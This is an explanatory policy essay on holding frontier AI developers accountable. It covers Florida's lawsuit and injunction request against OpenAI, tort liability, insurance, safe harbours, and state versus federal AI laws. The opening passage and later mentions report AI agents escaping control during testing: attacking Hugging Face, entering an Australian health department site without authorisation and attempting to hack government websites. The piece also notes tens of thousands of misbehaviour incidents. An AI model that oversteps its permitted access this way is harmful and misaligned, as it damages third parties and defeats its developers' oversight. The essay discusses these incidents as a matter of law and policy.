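Florida asked for an order of this kind against OpenAI on 28 September 2026, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, argued that OpenAI cannot properly control its technology. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site, and attempts to hack US government websites. He also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of bad behaviour by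 models. Walker and Lotz add that the incidents varied in severity and most of those investigated so far had caused no known real-world harm.

A temporary injunction applies before trial, so judges usually want evidence that the state will probably win and that waiting would cause harm money cannot repair. They also consider the public interest, and millions of Floridians use ChatGPT. OpenAI had recently announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which makes the need for an order less obvious. A county judge in Florida may also be reluctant to control research in California. No ruling on the request was public by early December.

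An order to withdraw a model from the European market would also be costly. If a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue earned a fifth of it in Europe, each month out of that market would cost it more than $1 billion in sales. But the Commission may hesitate to use the power for anything except a serious danger, because withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model.

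Governments can also stop buying from a company. American agencies can bar a contractor that has behaved badly from all federal contracts, usually for up to three years. This is quicker than a trial, but it hurts only companies that sell a lot to the government. Officials can also use it for other purposes, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Should executives pay?

A company's shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while a manager who skipped a test may already have collected a bonus for launching on time. Florida is therefore suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office names Altman personally in nine of its ten counts, all except fraudulent misrepresentation.

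Executives can be liable for wrongs they personally took part in, but they are not automatically liable for everything their companies do. Florida therefore alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production, and that he pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review, although OpenAI's scientists had urged caution. The state must prove what he knew and decided, which is harder than proving what OpenAI did.

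Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who attacked Florida State University in 2025. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to show, for most serious crimes, that someone at OpenAI had a guilty state of mind.

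Executives can be convicted of some crimes because they had the authority to prevent them. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over a rat infestation in one of its food warehouses. He was fined $250. The penalty for vouching for false accounts is much harsher. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

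Legislators could require a developer's chief executive to certify each year that the company had followed its safety framework, with a personal penalty for knowingly signing a false statement. None of the three state laws on frontier AI has such a requirement. An executive who has to sign will probably ask more questions first. But companies often insure executives against lawsuits or reimburse them, so the law would have to limit this for a personal fine to hurt. A company might also try to make its head of safety sign instead, although that person may have no power to stop a launch.

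### How injured people can claim compensation

People injured by an AI model have to rely mainly on tort law, which lets victims sue those who wrongfully harmed them. They have three main kinds of claim.

In a *negligence* case, the court has to decide how much care was reasonable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose a filter costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $10 million of harm on average, so a developer that left it out would be negligent under this test. In real cases nobody knows these numbers, and courts rely on experts and on what other companies do.

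*Product liability* concerns defects in a product. Florida alleges that ChatGPT's design is defective by both of the usual tests, because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and OpenAI could have used a safer design. Florida also alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users of the dangers. Product liability is a form of strict liability, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness, though deciding whether a safer design was possible often raises the same arguments about carelessness.

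OpenAI can dispute whether a chatbot is a product, because courts have traditionally applied product liability rules to physical objects. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a company that made companion chatbots, but only where they concerned faults in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

The third kind of claim, strict liability for *abnormally dangerous activities*, applies to activities such as blasting with explosives. The company pays for the damage however careful it was, because the activity remains very dangerous even when people do it well. No American court has yet treated training AI models as one of these activities.

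The claims differ in how they treat a user who misuses a model and a model that acts by itself.

| Claim | If a user misuses the model | If the model acts on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The developer may escape liability if it could not have foreseen the crime | The victim must show carelessness in training, testing or monitoring |
| Product liability | The developer may be liable if the misuse was foreseeable and a safer design would have prevented it | Could apply to a model on sale, but probably not to one still in testing |
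| Abnormally dangerous activity | Unclear if the user meant to do harm | The developer pays even if it was careful, provided the court accepts that the activity qualifies |

Developers will often argue that a criminal, not the model, caused the harm. In a separate federal case over the Florida State University shooting, a widow claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in its defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Courts do not usually hold the publisher of a general book on guns liable for a murder. A chatbot is different because it answers one person's questions and can respond to signs that he is planning an attack. But the plaintiff still has to show that the answers made a difference and that the attacker would not have found the same help elsewhere.

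A developer could try a similar argument by blaming the model for harm that nobody told it to do. Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can no longer defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

Even a victim who can show what happened may not recover the loss. If a model shut down a payment network, thousands of shops could lose a day's sales without any injury or property damage. Courts often refuse claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes. A cyberattack by an AI agent could therefore cause great economic damage, and the developer might owe compensation for only a fraction of it.

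### Where Florida's case stands

Florida filed its suit in a state court in Highlands County. Four of the ten counts come from the state's consumer protection law, and the others are mainly tort claims. The state wants damages, penalties, orders to change OpenAI's practices, and limits on collecting data from children under 13.

The case then went to federal court, but by 10 September a judge in Fort Pierce had sent it back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). One of Florida's claims relies on a federal law that protects children's privacy online, but the judge decided that this did not give a federal court jurisdiction over a state consumer case. Florida asked for the injunction less than three weeks later.

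The consumer claims look easier to win than the tort claims. Florida has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable customer, and it can compare advertisements that presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers with what OpenAI knew at the time. The tort claims require proof that ChatGPT caused particular injuries. Florida alleges several deaths, but also addiction and "cognitive decline" across the state, which would be very hard to trace to one product. The court may also ask why the state should collect damages for injuries to people who could sue for themselves.

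If Florida wins, other developers will learn that a general promise of safety can be expensive, but less about how to prevent catastrophes, because the complaint is mostly about a chatbot's effect on its users. The later request for an injunction also concerns the escaped agents, but nobody in the original case had to decide how a company should test a model that can hack.

### Disasters that no company could pay for

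Liability works less well as the possible harm grows. Suppose a model helped cause a million deaths and courts valued each at $10 million. The damages would be $10 trillion. Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion, so even if the company sold everything for that price, victims would receive less than a tenth of what they were owed. Shareholders would lose their investment but would not normally owe anything more.

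A company can't lose more than it is worth, which weakens its incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost society more than that. If a $10 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected cost to society is $1 billion. A company worth $850 billion has an expected loss of only $85 million, so a purely selfish one would refuse to spend $100 million on a precaution that removed the risk entirely.

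A large disaster could also destroy the evidence of what caused it. A terrorist might have used ordinary textbooks and three models, two of them with published weights, and kept no records. Each developer could then blame the others. A court can force companies to hand over logs only if someone knows which companies to sue.

### Compulsory insurance and larger damages

If a developer cannot pay for the harm it might cause, legislators could require it to buy insurance. A developer that could not find an insurer would then have to change its plans.

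The United States has required nuclear power plants to have insurance since 1957. Each operator must now buy $500 million of private cover for each plant. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Frontier developers could share losses in the same way, which might make them less willing to tolerate a careless rival.

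Insurers set prices by looking at past losses, so they have little basis for pricing an AI catastrophe, which has never happened. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers can also run out of money. The nuclear industry's insurance fund would cover less than 1% of a $10 trillion loss, and Congress limited the industry's liability in exchange for the insurance. If legislators set the required coverage too low, an AI developer might treat insurance as another business expense.

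In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a way to hold developers liable for risking disasters too large to insure. Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI and require insurance. When a developer caused a smaller accident that it could pay for, courts would add *punitive damages*, a sum beyond what the victim lost, for the larger disaster it had risked. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

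In the example, the disaster costs society $1 billion on average and the company only $85 million, which leaves $915 million that the company can ignore. Suppose the same practice also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident. If a court added $9.15 billion to the damages for that accident, the company would expect to pay the missing $915 million, and would have the right incentive before any disaster happened. But if the chance of a minor accident were only 1 in 1,000, the court would have to add $915 billion, which the company could not pay either. Weil's method therefore works only for disasters that usually follow some warning, such as a minor accident.

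The attack on Hugging Face could be such a warning, since it did modest damage but showed that a company could lose control of its agents. A court would have to estimate how likely the same carelessness was to cause something far worse. Experts' estimates might easily differ by a factor of 100, and the damages would differ by as much. Another obstacle is the US Supreme Court's 2003 ruling that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. If the minor accident had cost $50 million, an award of $9.15 billion would be 183 times the loss.

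The simpler parts of Weil's proposal remain workable despite these objections. A legislature could make developers strictly liable for damage caused by agents that escape from tests, and require them to carry enough insurance to pay for it. Courts already know how to measure that damage, and victims like Hugging Face would not have to prove which precaution the developer had failed to take.

### Should careful companies be safe from lawsuits?

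Some proposals would create a *safe harbour*, which reduces liability for developers that meet certain conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could volunteer for inspection by a private body that the government had authorised. If that body certified that a company met a heightened standard of care, victims could no longer sue the company in tort when a customer misused its model.

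A developer cannot control everything its customers do, and a jury that has just heard about a terrible crime may think that any precaution the company left out was obvious. Under Ball's plan, a company would learn in advance what it had to do. A company that disliked all the certifying bodies could stay out of the plan and keep its ordinary liability. The plan might also get companies to take precautions before an accident, which lawsuits can do only through the threat of liability.

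The protection covers only misuse by customers, so a developer whose agents broke into another company on their own would still be liable. It also does not affect consumer protection or civil rights law, so Florida could still bring its claims about misleading advertisements.

Protecting certified companies from lawsuits could leave victims without compensation. Someone injured by a criminal who used a certified company's model could sue the criminal, who may have no money, but not the company. The company would also lose its financial reason to do more than the certifier required. If it discovered a new danger the week after its inspection, it would no longer have to fear a lawsuit for failing to act. A fairer version would withdraw the protection when a company knew of a danger and ignored it.

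In 2026, Illinois legislators considered giving developers much more generous protection from liability. Under SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. The bill did not expressly require it to keep following the protocol afterwards.

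The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. As a result, a developer whose carelessness killed 100 people could have owed their families nothing, even though it would have owed compensation under ordinary law if it had killed 99.

The developer would have written the protocol itself, and no official had to approve it. The protocol needed to give only a "high-level summary" of matters such as its tests and thresholds. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or letting a federal agency test its models, which would have brought some outside scrutiny, but a developer with its own protocol did not have to do either.

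Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have taken away much of victims' right to compensation for very little in return, because developers were already publishing safety plans and California already required them to. Supporters of such a bill can argue that one clear standard would encourage companies to publish their plans, and that the threat of ruinous lawsuits could drive useful research out of the state. The legislature instead enacted SB 315, which requires audits and leaves the right to sue unchanged.

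Other industries have had to do more in return for such protection from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a medical device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's full review. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application and could refuse it. Since 1988 people injured by certain vaccines have been able to claim from a federal fund without proving that anyone was at fault. Manufacturers are protected from most lawsuits, and a tax on each dose pays for the fund.

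A safe harbour for AI could protect a developer only for models that independent experts had examined, and require it to pay into a fund for anyone those models injured despite its precautions. Victims would be better off than they are now, when they may spend years trying to prove which mistake caused their injury. To keep the developer careful, its contributions could rise after each accident, as a driver's insurance premium does.

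## Which government should set the rules?

Frontier developers sell the same models almost everywhere, so several governments can regulate the same conduct at once. For example, a safe harbour in Illinois would not stop a lawsuit under California law, and neither state can decide a company's legal duties in Europe. In the United States, the Trump administration wants Congress to replace the states' AI laws with one national law.

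### How far a state or the EU can reach

Governments usually regulate foreign companies by setting rules for doing business with local customers. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and providers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there.

American states can do something similar. California bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs, but the US Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023. California could defend SB 53 the same way, as a condition for selling models to Californians.

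A state can also regulate what happens on its own territory. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate how they use a model internally even if they never sell it. New York's law covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

California would find it much harder to regulate a model that a company trains and uses only in Texas. If the model helped to build a second one that Californians could buy, the state might argue that the internal use was part of how the company made its product, just as the way pigs are raised is part of how pork is produced. No court has ruled on that argument. The EU has a similar problem with a model that nobody offers to Europeans, because the duties it imposes depend on a company placing the model on the European market.

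State laws are hard to enforce against a foreign company that publishes its model's weights. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases the weights for download. The EU treats a free download as a way of placing a model on the market, so Article 55 applies. The laboratory also meets California's definition of a frontier developer, but a California court would need some connection between the laboratory and the state, and downloads there might not be enough. Even if the state won, it would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in America, and no court order could recall the copies. Officials could act against local businesses that host or run the model, but none of the three state laws puts duties on those businesses.

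### The Trump administration against state AI laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call *preemption*. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. The president cannot do either alone, and Congress has so far refused to block state AI regulation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such regulation from a budget bill.

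President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. According to CSIS, the order created a task force to challenge these laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". Most of the money at stake was for broadband. The order also asked the federal communications and trade regulators to consider whether their existing powers could override state rules. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light-touch law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

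The legal basis for each of these moves is doubtful. The pork ruling is an obstacle to any claim that state laws interfere with commerce between states. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency generally can't attach conditions to a grant unless Congress authorised them. Congress has also never given either regulator clear authority over how companies develop AI. The administration's best legal argument may be that state laws compel speech, as xAI already argues in its challenge to California's training-data law.

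The order did not stop states from passing frontier AI laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and Governor Pritzker signed the stricter Illinois law the following July. California's law remains in force. The threat to federal funding may have discouraged legislators in poorer states, but that would be hard to detect. Democratic senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, proposed the GUARDRAILS Act to block the order so that states would not lose federal money for regulating AI, according to Maui Now.

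California's legislators were willing to let federal rules replace part of their own law. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard, and then does, meets California's reporting duty even if the federal rules don't require it to tell California anything. If it breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53.

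This option applies only to incident reports, so a company would still owe California its safety framework and transparency reports. SB 53 also stops Californian cities and counties from making their own new rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, evidently to avoid a patchwork of rules within the state.

### One national law or several state laws?

The White House argued that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation", Maui Now reported. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that the United States had already learned from other digital technologies that a patchwork is costly and confusing. Londono thinks a federal law could help consumers and companies, but only if it replaces the state laws.

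So far the three frontier laws hardly conflict. A company that publishes one thorough safety framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor for Illinois has done most of what the three states require. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills. Complying would cost more if more states joined in with different definitions, or if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

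There are better reasons for a national law than reducing paperwork. Federal officials have access to secret intelligence about weapons and foreign spies that a state emergency office doesn't have. A catastrophe would not be confined to one state. When California's rules change how a company treats the whole country, people in Ohio have to live with the results but can't vote for the legislators who made the rules.

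On the other side, CSIS describes the states as test beds whose results should inform a federal law. Legislators have already learned something about what can pass. None of the newer state bills CSIS examined includes the shutdown requirement from California's vetoed SB 1047. California and New York considered mandatory outside audits and then dropped them, while Illinois kept them. After 2028, Congress should be able to see whether the Illinois audits find anything useful.

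The state laws are badly designed as experiments, though, because the same few companies must obey all of them. If Anthropic becomes more careful in 2028, nobody will know whether the cause was the Illinois audit, New York's new office, the European Commission or a recent embarrassing incident.

States can also act when federal officials don't. California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and a state legislator has proposed making companies report any loss of control. If Congress had barred states from regulating AI development, that reporting requirement would have had to come from Congress. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged Senate leaders in September to set a strong national minimum standard and let states add to it.

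A national minimum would address most of the concern about weak federal rules, but it would not give companies the uniformity they want. Whether uniformity is worth limiting state laws depends on the quality of the federal law. ARI would accept limited preemption of state law only if it came with government-set standards, independent checks and a procedure for stopping dangerous models.

### What the federal proposals would do

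In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would apply much of the states' approach nationally, including safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would license private auditors. Its authorised budget would be $100 million a year, while it currently gets $15 million.

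Fines could reach $1 million a day, so how well they deter depends on how many days a court counts. In the earlier example of a company that gains $100 million by skipping an outside test, a fine for one week would be at most $7 million. But if a court counted every day until the company ran the test, a year's delay could cost $365 million, which would deter the company even if it expected only a 50% chance of having to pay.

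For three years, the draft would preempt state laws that specifically target AI development, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) treats as one of the draft's key provisions. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and that state attorneys general would help enforce the national version. The draft would also displace California's training-data law, which would make xAI's lawsuit largely pointless. States could still regulate models once companies deploy them. General consumer protection and nuisance laws would also survive, so California could probably continue its case against OpenAI.

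The distinction between development and deployment matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. The draft would bar states from passing new laws specifically about such tests, the area where current state laws are weakest. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for the idea.

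Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part into a separate bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fixes two problems with the state laws. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model, and any theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. It also defines a "large" developer partly by spending, as one that has had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over the past three years. The start-up in the earlier table, which spends $700 million a year on research but earns $100 million, would qualify in its second year at that rate. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that the lightest duties have no revenue test, and estimates that the heaviest would apply to about five companies.

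The largest companies would need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. But the test of adequacy is odd, because a company passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $50 billion, so the model could pass, even though few of the people at risk would agree to those odds.

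The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If companies learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

An employee of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI companies, welcomed the bill's narrower preemption of state laws, according to Capitol Releases. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, still presented it as an alternative to a "fifty-state" patchwork, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

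In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would override state AI laws and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the federal government block an unsafe model, a decision that could be challenged in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to Reuters' unnamed sources. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

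Other Democrats have their own plans. Schatz and Mark Warner put forward a bill in September. Schatz told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that he wanted Congress to act before something "horrifying" happened. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised concerns about the negotiations. In October she released a framework that gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

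Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic's would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, much like the state laws, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Another blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would make companies submit models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and a company could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. The blueprint also relies on private assessors and on liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour.

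ARI's own blueprint relies least on companies and private firms. It would cover developers that have trained a frontier model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would do all the checks at first, and private verifiers could join later. Trahan's draft would protect licensed verifiers from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. ARI would allow verifiers limited protection only while the government was doing the same checks, since a verifier that nobody can sue has less reason to be careful.

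| Proposal | Who checks companies | What the government could do | Effect on state law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Private organisations with a federal licence | Set minimum standards; seek fines of up to $1 million a day and court orders | Displaces laws aimed at AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yearly auditor; licensed organisations for the largest developers | Set minimum requirements for safety frameworks; license and remove verifiers | Narrower than the June draft |
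| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Disputed | Block unsafe models, subject to appeal | Overrides state AI laws |
| ARI blueprint | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Set binding standards; penalise breaches; halt a model for 72 hours, or longer with a court's help | Replaces only state duties that are equivalent or weaker; ends after nine years unless renewed |

None of these had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, which puts Cantwell in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Sweeping preemption now looks less likely, because much of the opposition to it has come from Democrats. But President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a strong federal law without any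 preemption may be just as hard to pass.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China already checks many AI services before launch. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider whose public service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules deal with discrimination, privacy and accuracy, but also require content to uphold "core socialist values". They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not apply to a laboratory's internal use of a dangerous model. A government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework*, updated in 2025, discusses loss of control over AI and the help AI could give with weapons, but it does not bind companies.

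South Korea's law is closer to California's. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, if they meet some further criteria, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's limit for one violation. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

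The United Kingdom has relied on companies' cooperation. Its AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced government testers in the world, but it tests companies' models by agreement and cannot stop a release. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to do so.

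### Would strict rules drive development abroad?

Companies often warn that they will leave a place with strict rules. A company that left California would still have to follow the state's rules for everything it sells there, just as American companies have to follow the EU's rules when they sell in the EU. Leaving might help it escape rules about testing or internal use, so a legislature that wants to regulate those should worry more about relocation than one that only regulates products on sale.

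Regulation can reduce innovation. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, caused about a third of the apps in Google's app store to leave and cut the number of new apps by about half. But the GDPR applies to small app makers as well as large ones, while a frontier AI law with a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. If compliance took 50 people at $1 million each a year, it would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of its annual revenue at the latest rate.

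There is little direct evidence on whether strict rules drive frontier AI developers away. Leading developers have stayed in California since SB 53 took effect, but that law requires little that they weren't already doing, so we can infer almost nothing from this about how they would respond to a stricter one. Strict rules can also leave people without access to a product even if no developer moves. In 2024, for example, Meta's licence for some of its Llama models excluded users based in the EU.

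Whether a rule would cause American companies to lose their lead to China depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals. If a rule adds two weeks of testing before each release but doesn't interrupt research, each product comes out two weeks later, and the company's lead in the market stays at about five and a half months. If the rule slows research itself by 10%, the company loses more than a month of its lead every year, and the whole lead in about five years. So legislators who are worried about China have less reason to object to outside tests and incident reports than to limits on training or internal use, although those limits may prevent more harm.

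Companies may face government restrictions even without a clear law. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, says officials did not explain why the Trump administration lifted its June restrictions on foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. It argues that arbitrary interventions like this also slow innovation, and that companies would be better off with compulsory vetting under predictable rules. An unexplained ban on foreign customers is surely worse for a company trying to sell abroad than having to publish a safety framework.

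Shared rules can also make it cheaper to be careful. In the earlier example of two competing companies, a penalty of more than $2 billion would lead both to test fully, and both would be better off. But if the penalty applied only to company A, A would test fully and earn $2 billion, while B would cut its testing and earn $7 billion.

A national law could therefore reduce the competitive pressure between OpenAI and Anthropic, and European rules could do the same for any companies that want European customers. Neither would do much about pressure from a rival in China that sells mainly at home. To reduce that pressure, the American and Chinese governments would need similar rules and some way to check each other's companies, including the models they use only in-house.
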